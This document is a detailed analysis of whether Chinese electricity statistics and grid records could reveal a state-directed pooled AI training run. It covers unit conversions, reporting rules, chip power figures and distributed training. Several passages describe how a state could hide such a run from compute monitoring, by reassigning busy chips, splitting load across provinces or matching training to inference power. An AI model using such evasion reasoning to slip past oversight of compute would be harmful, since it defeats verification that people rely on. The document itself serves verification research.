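# Electricity and grid data as evidence of concentrated AI training in China

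## Power use, grid records and the question of pooled computing

China's AI chips are spread among many owners, including cloud companies, telecom operators and research laboratories. If the government wanted a model that no single owner had the resources to train, it could bring together chips from several of them under its own direction for a *pooled training run*. The chips would need a great deal of power, and state-owned grid companies deliver most of China's electricity and meter their large customers, so electricity records are an obvious place to look for evidence of such a run. Whether outsiders could detect it depends on how large the load would be relative to the rest of the grid, and on how much of the grid companies' data they can see.

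A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model starts as a huge set of numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. Chips process a batch of text or other data, measure the error in the model's predictions, adjust each parameter slightly to reduce that error, and move on to the next batch. In a large run, many thousands of chips split each batch and usually have to exchange results before starting the next.

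A training run has a fixed amount of computing to complete, and every idle hour delays the model and wastes expensive hardware. Operators therefore run the cluster day and night for weeks or months, with short breaks when something fails. Office buildings and chatbot services, by contrast, use less power at night, when fewer people are using them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI hardware, lists sustained high power draw among the signs of a large training run.

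Three kinds of records bear on the question: published power statistics, the grid companies' meter and dispatch data, and records of the computing hubs' plans and power supply. The hubs are eight regions that the government named for data centre construction under its East Data West Computing plan. The statistics and much of the hub planning are public, but only the grid companies and the officials they report to have the meter and dispatch data.

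### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Electricity records mix two quantities, power and energy. Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, and is the quantity that appears on a bill. A 2-kilowatt kettle that runs for half an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A billion kilowatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), a convenient unit for a country's electricity use.

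A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses

$$1\ \text{GW} \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} = 8{,}760\ \text{GWh} = 8.76\ \text{TWh}.$$

Statistics mostly give energy, and the interesting question is usually about power, so the sum has to run backwards:

$$\text{average load} = \frac{\text{energy used in the period}}{\text{hours in the period}}.$$

An entry of 0.72 TWh for a 30-day month, which has 720 hours, means an average load of 1 GW. The actual load could have been a steady 1 GW, or 2 GW for half the month and zero for the rest. The length of the reporting period also affects how large a run appears. A 1 GW run that lasts 100 days uses 2.4 TWh, which is an average load of close to 1 GW for about three months in a monthly table but 0.27 GW in an annual table.

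Chinese tables often report electricity in units of 100 million kWh, or 0.1 TWh. One unit over a 30-day month corresponds to an average load of about 139 MW, so a table rounded to whole units cannot show changes much smaller than that.

### From a meter to a published table

When a server hall in Guizhou, a south-western province with many data centres, uses a kilowatt-hour at three in the morning, a meter at the site records it. No later record of that use will be more detailed. The grid company has the customer's name and address, the account, the size of the connection and the time of use.

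Even here the evidence is incomplete, because a meter measures electricity, not computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for verifying international AI agreements, puts the continuous draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). A utility can see a load of that size, but hundreds of data centres around the world exceed it, and smaller steady loads also include large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses. Faster meters would help. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) identified simulated training runs from the rhythm of the batches in a site's total power, but they needed at least two readings a second, or more than five million a month, which is far more than billing requires.

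The provincial grid company holds the record next. In Guizhou this is part of China Southern Power Grid, while State Grid covers most of the country. The company keeps the full account for billing but combines customers by industry in its reports. A data centre's electricity use most likely falls under *internet data services*, the closest category in the official statistics. Under the National Bureau of Statistics' (国家统计局) energy reporting rules, *能源统计报表制度* (2024), local power companies send monthly totals to their provincial statistics bureau, which passes them to the national bureau between the 9th and the 13th of the following month. The national bureau waives the return for January.

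For each category, the blank form has columns for the month's use, the same month a year earlier, the running total for the year, the percentage changes and the share of all consumption. It has no columns for customers, sites or hours. The local version that the Shanghai statistics bureau (上海市统计局) issued as *能源统计报表制度* (2025) has the same layout, and State Grid's Shanghai company fills it in. The figures are therefore added up before the statisticians receive them, and the detail an analyst would most want stays with the grid company.

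Chinese officials also have energy returns from individual companies. Service companies that use the equivalent of 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year or more must file a quarterly return online, under their own name, reporting the electricity they have used so far that year. At the bureau's conversion rate of 0.1229 kg of coal per kilowatt-hour, the threshold is 81 GWh a year, an average load of about 9.3 MW. The operator of almost any large AI site would exceed it, unless its corporate form or industry classification kept it out of the survey. Shanghai sets a much lower threshold for information technology companies, 500 tonnes, which is an average load of less than half a megawatt. The returns give totals by company, not by building, and the Statistics Law requires the officials who handle them to keep them secret. Still, the statistical system should already contain a list of large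 computing companies and their power use.

Each province's annual energy balance covers all energy use "except the military system", while the monthly electricity form covers all consuming units and households, with no such exception. Electricity used for a pooled training run on a military site might therefore appear in the monthly total but not in the annual balance.

Grid companies also record electricity use at dispatch centres, the control rooms where they balance supply and demand. Because balancing is continuous while billing is monthly, dispatch records show the hour of use, which the billing statistics omit. They mostly don't identify the customer, however. A server hall's use is usually counted in the provincial load along with that of street lights and smelters, although the engineers in the control room may well know the largest sites individually.

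Under rules that the National Energy Administration (国家能源局) issued as *能源行业监测统计调查制度* (2018) and that ran until July 2021, State Grid and Southern Grid reported the previous day's figures for each provincial grid by 1 p.m. every working day. These covered total generation, thermal generation, electricity received from other grids, peak output and peak load. A separate daily form had entries for individual long-distance lines between regions. The administration did not publish any of these figures under the scheme, but compiled a monthly digest and circulated it on its internal network.

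The 2018 rules defined "electricity use" as the output of the plants under the dispatch centre's control plus what the grid received from elsewhere. This would exclude power that a plant outside the centre's control supplied directly to a neighbouring user. *How to Catch a GPU* names off-grid generation as an easy way to hide from power monitoring, and the daily figures would have missed it.

The rules in force since April 2024, *电力企业信息报送规定* (on information reporting by power companies), leave the administration at least as well informed. Companies must file daily reports by noon the next day and monthly reports by the 8th. They must also connect the relevant information systems to the regulator's and send real-time data. The list of routine reports does not include individual customers' consumption, but the regulator may demand further information when its duties require it. An official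 with a good reason could therefore probably learn within a day how much power a single site in Guizhou draws. The regulator decides what to publish and when.

That asymmetry is worse than the usual gap between a government and the public because the state that would direct a pooled run also supervises the grid companies and decides which figures to publish. In most searches for hidden activity, the record-keeper at least has no stake in the outcome. The 2024 rules penalize power companies that file false information or conceal important facts. These penalties protect the regulator, but they don't help foreign readers of the monthly tables if the regulator itself chooses to withhold information.

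The China Electricity Council, the industry's association, sends the statistics bureau monthly figures on generation by province and type of plant, and on the flow of electricity between provinces. State Grid separately reports national generation every five days. These figures all concern supply, so they could show that a province had begun to use or import more power, but not who was using it.

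The bureau publishes the results as totals. The summary of its energy surveys, *能源统计调查制度主要内容*, provides for monthly and annual publication on its website, at press conferences and in yearbooks. China used 10,368.2 TWh of electricity in 2025, 5.0% more than the year before, according to National Energy Administration figures reported in the bureau's newspaper, 中国信息报 (2026). Industry and construction used 6,636.6 TWh, services 1,994.2 TWh, households 1,588.0 TWh and farming 149.4 TWh. The services figure includes electricity used by server halls but does not show it separately.

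China's electricity consumption in 2025 was equivalent to an average load of about 1,184 GW, so a site drawing 1 GW all year would account for less than a tenth of one per cent. Growth gives a slightly better comparison, but the effect of one such site would still be small. Consumption rose by about 494 TWh in 2025, equivalent to 56 GW running all year. One more gigawatt would have raised the growth rate by 0.09 percentage points, less than the 0.1-point precision of the administration's published figure. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026), the English announcement, gave the total as 10.4 trillion kWh, a rounding difference equivalent to 3.6 GW running all year.

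National electricity totals are close to useless for finding one training run. Provincial and industry figures are smaller, so a gigawatt is a far larger share of Guizhou's data centre consumption than of China's total consumption.

### Large sites in plain view

A sharp rise in such a category would not be suspicious in itself, because Chinese companies and local governments are openly building large AI sites and advertising the results. According to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), electricity use by internet data services in Guizhou rose 95% in 2025, and use at the Huawei Cloud data centre in Gui'an, in the same province, rose 56.9%. Public figures for a single customer are rare, but the Huawei figure is only a growth rate, which cannot be converted into megawatts without the level of use in either year.

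Reports from other places are similar. Ehangzhou's *China's total power use exceeds 10 trillion kWh in 2025* counts nearly 100 data centres in Hangzhou, reports a 47.2% rise in their power use, and attributes the growth in demand to AI. Sixth Tone's *Inside China's Historic Electricity Milestone and Clean Energy Revolution* (2026) describes data centres and other new industries spreading into Henan, Hebei, Sichuan, Anhui and Xinjiang. An analyst looking for a sudden computing load in Guizhou would find one, but it would have a well-known owner and a commercial explanation.

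It is easier to establish that large sites exist than to find out who uses them and for what, and power use is a poor guide to either question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or molecular dynamics. Even a meter that could do so would not show whether computing had been pooled, which depends on who owns the chips, who gives the orders and who gets the model. A company could train its own model in a data hall in spring and lend the same hall to a state programme in autumn, with nearly the same electricity bill for both seasons. If the state built new capacity for its run, there would at least be *added load*, meaning demand that did not exist before, but if it took over chips that were already busy, there would be only *reassigned load*, and total power use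 could stay the same.

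## How much power a pooled training run would draw

A pooled run could add more than a gigawatt to the grid or almost nothing, depending on how many chips it used, how efficient they were and whether they were already running. For a single site,

$$\text{site power} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{power per chip} \times \text{PUE} \times \text{utilisation}.$$

Power per chip is the chip's own draw plus its share of the draw of its server and the hall's network equipment. Multiplying it by the number of chips gives the *IT power*, the draw of the computing equipment without cooling and other overhead. *PUE* (power usage effectiveness) is a data centre's total power divided by its IT power, so a PUE of 1.3 means that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 30%. Utilisation is the average draw as a share of the maximum.

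The formula follows *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's default PUE at full load is 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. For Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server, by 1.14 for the other equipment in the hall, and by 1.4 for the building. At full load, each watt at the chip therefore becomes about 2.44 watts at the grid connection. Epoch AI estimates that data centres draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. A dedicated training run should be near the top of that range.

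### Chinese chips at Ulanqab

A campus in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, provides a figure for Chinese hardware. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), the site, which belongs to the data centre company VNET, has about 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 MW of IT power:

$$\frac{221\ \text{MW}}{123{,}000} \approx 1.8\ \text{kW per H100-equivalent}.$$

The chips are probably Huawei's Ascend 910C, and ByteDance may own and use them, though Epoch AI labels that speculative. One 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). At that ratio, Ulanqab would have about 162,000 physical chips, each drawing a little under 1.4 kW.

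Nobody outside has metered the site. Epoch AI typically counts the cooling units in satellite images, works out how much heat they could remove, and infers the IT power from that. It then infers the number of chips from the power and the most likely chip type. The 1.8 kW figure therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the chips are 910Cs. If the cooling estimate is wrong, the power and chip count are off by the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change. A mistake about the chip type would matter more, because the same 221 MW could run about 152,000 H100s, or enough Blackwell chips to make some 267,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Ulanqab means roughly 160 to 310 MW.

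Huawei's own campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, draws slightly more power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or 2.1 kW each, and some of the chips are the older Ascend 910B. The next generation may not lower the figure. A building due in early 2028 would add 135 MW but only about 37,000 H100-equivalents, or more than 3.6 kW each. This partly reflects the unit, which counts only the theoretical maximum of 8-bit operations per second and ignores memory and networking, where a newer chip may be much better.

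Using 1.8 kW, a PUE of 1.3 (halfway between the two defaults) and 80% utilisation, the sizes are:

| Computing power | IT power | Site power at full load | Average load | Energy in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 180 MW | 234 MW | 187 MW | 0.13 TWh |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents | 900 MW | 1,170 MW | 936 MW | 0.67 TWh |
| 1 million H100-equivalents | 1,800 MW | 2,340 MW | 1,872 MW | 1.35 TWh |

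Site power depends much more on the type of chip than on the PUE. Google averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, and the average for data centres of 30 MW and above is 1.44, so 500,000 H100-equivalents could draw between about 980 and 1,300 MW at the site.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives roughly 130 MW for 100,000 real H100s, far below the 234 MW in the table. Much of the gap arises because the 130 MW figure comes from Nvidia's server datasheet and leaves out the hall's other equipment and the cooling. Adding both brings 100,000 H100s to about 145 MW of IT power and 189 MW for the whole site, so on a like-for-like basis the Ascend chips need only about a quarter more power.

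The difference is wider against Nvidia's later chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 2,090 W of IT power for a Blackwell chip that does the work of 2.53 H100s, or 0.83 kW per H100-equivalent, less than half the Ulanqab figure. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, has nearly double the raw computing speed of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack but uses much more power. Based on the per-chip figures above, the Huawei machine would draw about three and a half times as much.

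A Chinese run on domestic chips would therefore appear as a larger load in electricity records than an American run of equal computing power. The rule of thumb in *How to Catch a GPU*, 10 MW for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, would underestimate the load by almost half before counting cooling. Including Nvidia chips or more efficient domestic ones in the pool would reduce the load. Scher and Thiergart cite an industry-wide gain in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. If China's chips improved at that rate, the 936 MW run in the table would need about 585 MW a year later.

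### The largest sites in the United States and China

Half a million H100-equivalents would be an enormous site by Chinese standards and a middling one by American standards. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the three biggest are Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, and the OpenAI Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The contrast with the two Chinese sites is much sharper in computing power than in electricity:

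| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |
| VNET Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.80 kW |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 kW |

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 but 18% of its IT power. To match Colossus 2 with Ascend 910C chips, China would need about 2 GW of IT power, which is more than any American site has today. Several American sites will reach or approach that level. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach about 2.3 GW in 2028, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. These figures are all capacities. A site may draw less power and may split its chips among many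 users and jobs, so a country's largest training run may not be in its largest data center.

One reported Chinese site is comparable in power capacity to the American ones. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware, in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which makes the GLM models, had finished a 1 GW data centre using only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who did not give the location, the cost or the chip supplier. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, attributed the gigawatt figure to people familiar with the matter and reported that the site would both train and run Z.ai's models. The company did not immediately comment.

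The gigawatt almost certainly describes the capacity of the building and its power supply, not the actual load. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 1.4 kW each, a full gigawatt of IT power would take about 730,000 of them, or four-fifths of those sold. If the gigawatt includes cooling, the number falls to about 560,000, which is still implausible for one company. Z.ai may have other suppliers or newer chips, but Tom's Hardware also notes that China can put up a 1 GW building much faster than it can make the chips to draw 1 GW. Cottier and Bye also found no site of this size when they searched China's main data centre hubs. Only two sites, Ulanqab and a Huawei campus in Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Either most of the Z.ai site is not yet running or the search missed it. Without a location, outsiders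 cannot match it to any province's electricity figures.

### New sites, idle chips and busy chips

The Z.ai site would be the easy case for an electricity analyst, because everything in it is new. A state that wanted a pooled run could build such a site, put idle chips to work, or take busy chips away from what they are doing. In each case the change in load is the site power at full load multiplied by the change in utilisation:

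$$\text{change in load} = \text{full-load power} \times (\text{utilisation after} - \text{utilisation before}).$$

Take a pool of 500,000 H100-equivalents, with a full-load power of 1,170 MW, that trains at 80% utilisation.

If the state builds a new site and fills it with new chips, the whole 936 MW is added load, because none of the chips were in use before the run. Over 30 days the run uses 0.67 TWh, or nearly seven of the 0.1 TWh units used in Chinese tables. The chips would be hard to get, since the pool would need about 658,000 Ascend 910Cs and Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The state would have to take most of a year's output from Huawei's other customers. It could instead move chips out of existing data centres, but that would move their load too, so consumption would fall in one province as it rose in another.

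Using idle chips for a pooled run adds less load than a new site would, because idle servers still power their processors, memory and fans. If an idle server draws a quarter of its maximum (an assumption, since the share varies by model), putting 500,000 completely idle H100-equivalents to work would add about 640 MW. But companies that can't buy enough chips are unlikely to leave that many unused. More likely, the chips have gaps in their schedules, which the pooled run would fill. If that raised average utilisation from 60% to 80%, for example, it would add 234 MW, a quarter of the load of a new site, or 0.17 TWh over 30 days.

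Epoch AI reports that operators have filled only about 76% of the racks in the Horinger New Area, the zone that contains Huawei's campus. The empty racks draw almost no power and, unlike idle chips, couldn't contribute to a training run until someone installed chips in them. If those chips were new, they would add new load to the grid, as a purpose-built site would, but there would be no construction to reveal it.

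Redirecting busy chips produces reassigned load, which leaves almost no evidence in electricity data. Suppose the same chips were already running at 75% of capacity, serving chatbots and training their owners' models, and the state switched them all to one run at 80%. Demand would rise by 59 MW, and consumption over 30 days by 0.04 TWh. A table rounded to whole units might not change.

A larger pooled run would be barely easier to detect in national electricity data. The 907,000 Ascend 910Cs sold by March 2026 amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents and would draw about 1.6 GW at full load with cooling. If the government commandeered all of them, which would be the largest pooling of computing power in China's history, the same step from 75% to 80% of full load would raise the country's average load by about 80 MW. That is 0.06 TWh in a month, against a national monthly average of 864 TWh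 in 2025. A rise from 60% to 80% would add about 0.23 TWh.

Power draw need not rise when chips switch from inference (answering users' requests) to training. In an illustrative example, Scher and Thiergart assume that training uses 40% of a chip's theoretical computing speed and inference only 20%. They note that a state could slow training to match inference, though it would then need twice the time or twice the chips. Power does not track computing speed exactly, but a government could keep its electricity figures flat in much the same way.

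If a pooled run took chips from other work, some of that work would move to other data centres, adding load at sites with no part in the run. Some of it would not get done, and customers would notice. Shortages are weak evidence too, because they also happen for commercial reasons. In July 2026 Moonshot, a rival of Z.ai, stopped taking new subscriptions after launching its Kimi K3 model, saying it wanted to keep its computing power for existing members.

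A pooled run might reassign existing load because that is hard to detect, and the limited supply of chips makes this more likely. A pool of 500,000 H100-equivalents would take 73% of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026. Most of those must already be running in data centres, so a government in a hurry could hardly avoid using them. This constraint will ease as production grows, and Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing is drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a nationwide network of AI data centres. New state-backed sites would add a lot of load, but their public purpose would explain it whether or not a single run was using them.

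### One run across many sites

If the state took chips from several owners, it could leave them in place only if the separate sites could train one model together. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an extreme case, a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 American sites. The calculation chooses the locations based on the spare capacity of existing gas power plants in the eastern United States.

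In data parallelism, each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes a share of every batch in proportion to its computing power. The sites then exchange and combine the adjustments calculated from their shares, and all make the same update so that the copies stay identical. The sites in the example form a ring with 4,800 km of fibre, and data can travel around it in both directions.

The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, training takes about 1.8 million updates, so the sites must complete one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI allows the exchange between sites at most a twentieth of that time, just under 250 milliseconds, which limits the delay to five days even if the chips are idle during it.

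Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a trip round the ring takes 24 milliseconds. An 8,000 km ring, long enough to include Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Guangdong and Guizhou, would need 40 milliseconds. Distance is therefore a minor problem compared with the volume of data. At 16 bits per parameter, every site has to send its neighbour about 1.15 petabits (million billion bits) at every update. Doing that in about 190 milliseconds requires a link of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

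A Chinese run would probably be smaller and so need less bandwidth between sites. With a tenth as many parameters and the same time between updates, 0.6 petabits per second would be enough. Modern training also includes a lot of work that needs far less communication between sites, such as generating synthetic data or having the model practise on problems. Epoch AI considered only pretraining, in which the model learns from ordinary text, because it is the hardest test. Other methods let sites exchange updates less often. Scher and Thiergart think that 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each could eventually replace one site with 100,000, and that a state could easily afford 30% higher costs.

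Network capacity limits how small the sites can be, though, because every site in a ring has to carry the update for the whole model, however few chips it has. A site with 5,000 chips in Nvidia's Blackwell racks would have about 2 petabits per second of outside network capacity in total, a third of what one link needs in the 72-trillion-parameter example. Smaller sites would therefore have to train a smaller model or exchange updates less often.

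The demonstrations so far are more modest than the 23-site plan. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart. China may have some of the necessary fibre. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a research network, the Future Network Test Facility, that has connected 40 cities since December 2025 and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. But this is a blog post by a data centre contractor, and the percentage is hard to interpret without the size of the model and the number of chips. A pool drawn from several owners would also have to combine different kinds of chips. According to Chang, Z.ai has just bought XCore Sigma, whose software helps AI chips from different vendors work efficiently, though Z.ai has enough commercial reasons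 to want that software without planning a pooled run.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to spread out only when they can't get enough power in one place, because each additional site adds failures, permits and engineering work. Power is less of a constraint in China, which has long-distance lines that can each carry more than 10 GW. A Chinese pool would instead spread out because the chips were already scattered or because someone wanted to keep each load small.

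The load at each site depends on how the run is divided. The 23 sites in the Epoch AI example range from 307 to 779 MW, or 3% to 8% of the total. A run on 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw 936 MW. Divided in the same proportions, that is 29 to 73 MW a site, within the range of ordinary commercial data centres. But published figures are provincial totals, so splitting the load among more sites in the same province would not lower the reported figure. Six of the 23 American sites are in Illinois and together account for 24% of the power. A Chinese province with the same share would have to supply about 220 MW, or 0.16 TWh a month. If the state divided the load equally among eight provinces instead, each would supply 117 MW, or 0.08 TWh a month, less than one unit in the Chinese tables.

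## What monthly power statistics show

China's monthly national power statistics include a category for internet data services, which is small enough that one new gigawatt would change it noticeably. But the category covers less than half of the electricity that China's computing centres use and is already growing by more than 3 GW a year.

### Release dates and local tables

The National Energy Administration released its figures for May 2026 on 18 June, for June on 15 July, for July on 21 August and for October on 23 November, which is 15 to 23 days after the end of each month. January's figures take longer because they come out with February's. In 2026 they came out on 17 March, when Mysteel, a market information company, reported a 6.1% rise in consumption over the two months. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Energy Production from January to February 2026* (2026) also combined the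 two months for coal, oil, gas and power output.

These delays are long compared with a training run. A 100-day run that began on 1 October would have been more than half finished when the first figure covering it appeared. If it had begun on 1 January, it would have had 25 days left when the first figure appeared, and that figure would have been a total for 59 days that included the Lunar New Year, when many factories close.

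The administration's 2026 releases give the national total, figures for the three main sectors and households, and separate figures for a few fast-growing industries, including internet data services and electric vehicle charging.

Provincial and city tables may give only broader groups. The July 2024 issue of *内蒙古统计月报* (2024), Inner Mongolia's monthly statistical bulletin, has ten rows for electricity: the total, the three main sectors, industry, manufacturing, construction, and households as a whole, in towns and in the countryside. The regional power industry association supplies the data. The bulletin has no row for data centres and doesn't break down electricity by city, although it does so for economic output, investment and retail sales.

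Other tables in the bulletin are more informative about data centres than the electricity table. Investment in information transmission, software and IT services rose 125.3% across Inner Mongolia in the first seven months of 2024. In the first half of the year, the revenue of larger service companies fell 3.9% across the region but rose 54.3% in Ulanqab, the city with the VNET campus. Telephone networks or unrelated businesses could account for some of this growth, but these tables are a good place to start looking for new computing sites.

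Guangzhou's statistics bureau (广州市统计局) publishes a more detailed table, but only once a year. It lists 3.81 TWh of electricity use in 2023 for all information transmission, software and IT services, up from 3.43 TWh in 2022. The 2023 figure is equivalent to an average load of 435 MW for the city's data centres, telephone networks and software offices together. A 1 GW site running all year would use more than twice as much, so it would be obvious in this row if the grid company counted it there. However, an annual table would probably come out after the training run had ended.

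### The internet data services series

The national series is easier to follow. The May and January–May figures below come from 朱 (2026), *互联网数据服务业用电同比增超四成，AI热潮正转化为真实电力需求*, and the first-half figures from 王 (2026), *今年上半年全社会用电量同比增长5.3%*. The July figures come from China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026), and the October figures from Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026). Dividing each figure by one plus its growth rate gives the level a year earlier.

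| Period in 2026 | Electricity use | Growth on a year earlier | Implied use a year earlier | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–May | 40.28 TWh | 44.6% | 27.86 TWh | 11.1 GW |
| May | 9.05 TWh | 45.4% | 6.22 TWh | 12.2 GW |
| January–June | 49.4 TWh | 44% | 34.3 TWh | 11.4 GW |
| July | 9.9 TWh | 40.1% | 7.07 TWh | 13.3 GW |
| October | 9.9 TWh | 34.7% | 7.35 TWh | 13.3 GW |

The category grew by 40.8% year on year over the first ten months. Its growth rate has been falling, but mostly because the base is larger. The year-on-year increase was 2.8 TWh in both May and July, and 2.6 TWh in October.

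July and October have the same total, although data centres need more cooling in July. Computing load may therefore have risen between the two months while lower cooling demand hid the increase. For example, if the average PUE had been 1.30 in July and 1.25 in October, the same 13.3 GW would have included about 0.4 GW more IT power in October.

The figures in the table imply that the category used about 78 TWh in 2025. It used 34.3 TWh in the first half of the year and a little over 7 TWh in each of July and October. If the other four months were similar, the second half came to about 44 TWh. The estimate could be off by two or three TWh. The 2024 total was a little over 49 TWh, since a China Electricity Council official quoted by 王 described use in the first half of 2026 as close to the 2024 total. Use therefore probably grew by about half in 2025.

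A broader category would have hidden most of that growth. S&P Global reports a rise of only 17% in 2025 for IT-related industries as a whole.

The national level also helps interpret the 95% rise in electricity use by Guizhou's data services in 2025, because the administration's annual announcement gave the growth rate without a level. A 1 GW site running all year uses 8.76 TWh. For the increase to include such a site, Guizhou's data services would have had to use at least 9.2 TWh in 2024, nearly a fifth of the national category, which seems high for one province, even one with so many data centres. A 1 GW run lasting 100 days uses only 2.4 TWh, which would fit within the increase if the 2024 level was about 2.5 TWh, a twentieth of the national category. The 95% rise could therefore easily include a large training run alongside commercial growth.

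The industry attributes the national growth to the use of AI as well as its training. In September 2026 the China Electricity Council described a shift from mostly training to a balance of training and inference, and said China's AI services were processing about a thousand times as many tokens each day as two years earlier. It also put the category's electricity use so far in 2026 at "over 60 TWh", which is too vague to be very useful, since the first seven months came to 59.3 TWh and a typical August would have brought the total to about 69 TWh.

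### Data centres in other categories

At a meeting in Shenzhen in May 2026, the National Energy Administration also put the 2025 electricity use of all computing centres at 170 TWh, or 1.6% of national consumption, according to 廖 (2026), *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*. That is an average load of 19.4 GW. If internet data services used about 78 TWh, that category covered about 46% of the total, and the tables recorded the other 92 TWh, or 10.5 GW of average load, under other categories.

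*Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) explains that official statistics in many countries put data centres under broad categories such as information and communication technology or commercial electricity use. Smaller server rooms often share a meter with the rest of an office block or campus, so their use is counted under the building's category. Estimates of the world's data centre consumption in 2020 therefore range from 196 to 1,200 TWh.

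China has two large grid companies and could in principle keep a complete register of data centres, but Wang and colleagues found that few such schemes have succeeded. Several agencies oversee data centre projects and often approve them before the grid companies have planned the supply. The grid company typically becomes involved only when the site needs a connection. It then relies on the customer to state how much power the site needs, without details such as the number of racks.

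Working out which Chinese data centres fall outside the category requires some inference. *数字经济及其核心产业统计分类（2021）*, the official classification of digital industries, builds on the national industry classification and covers activities whose purpose is to provide digital goods or services. A steelmaker's server hall that serves only its own factories would not qualify, and if the grid companies apply a similar test, they would count the hall under steel. A telecom operator's machine rooms are probably counted under telecommunications, a bank's under finance and a university's under education.

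This matters more for a pooled training run than for an ordinary one, because the chips would come from different kinds of owner. A cloud company's electricity use is probably counted under internet data services, but a telecom operator's or a research laboratory's may not be. If the state used a laboratory's chips in place, the monthly figure for data services might not change. If it moved them to a cloud company's data center, use would rise in data services and fall in research, and an analyst who followed only data services would mistake the move for new demand.

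Reclassifying existing electricity use could raise reported consumption for internet data services as much as a new data center would. If the grid companies moved a tenth of the missing 92 TWh into the category, it would grow by 9.2 TWh a year. That is an average load of 1.05 GW, about what a new 1 GW site would add.

The 170 TWh total avoids most of these classification problems, but the administration gave only one figure for the whole year, nearly five months after the year ended. The total also looks rounded to the nearest 10 TWh, which is equivalent to 1.1 GW running all year.

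The administration's forecast suggests that the monthly category may become less representative. The administration expects computing to use about 800 TWh in 2030, rising by an average of more than 100 TWh a year. At the growth rate of the first ten months, internet data services would add about 32 TWh in 2026. For the forecast to hold, either the category's growth must speed up greatly or most of the new demand must come from data centres outside it.

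### One gigawatt in October 2026

October 2026 is a good month for testing how visible a large site would be, because several other factors also affected electricity use that month. A site drawing 1 GW for all 744 hours of the month would use 0.74 TWh. That would be 0.09% of national consumption (870.9 TWh) and 7.5% of consumption by internet data services (9.9 TWh).

Households made a much larger difference. Yicai Global's *China's Household Electricity Use Falls 6.4% in October* (2026) puts their use at 108.1 TWh, down 7.4 TWh from a year earlier, or 9.9 GW of average load. The National Energy Administration attributed the fall mainly to the weather. October 2025 was unusually hot in eastern and central China, and air conditioning helped push household use up by 23.9%. Mysteel also mentions cold weather in the north that month. October 2026 had no long heatwaves. The difference in weather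 between the two Octobers therefore changed national demand by about as much as ten 1 GW sites would.

Electric-vehicle charging and battery-swapping services used 18.6 TWh, up 59.4%. The increase was 6.9 TWh, or 9.3 GW on average. These services accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in the service sector's electricity use, while internet data services accounted for only a quarter. Heavy industry's use fell for the third month in a row.

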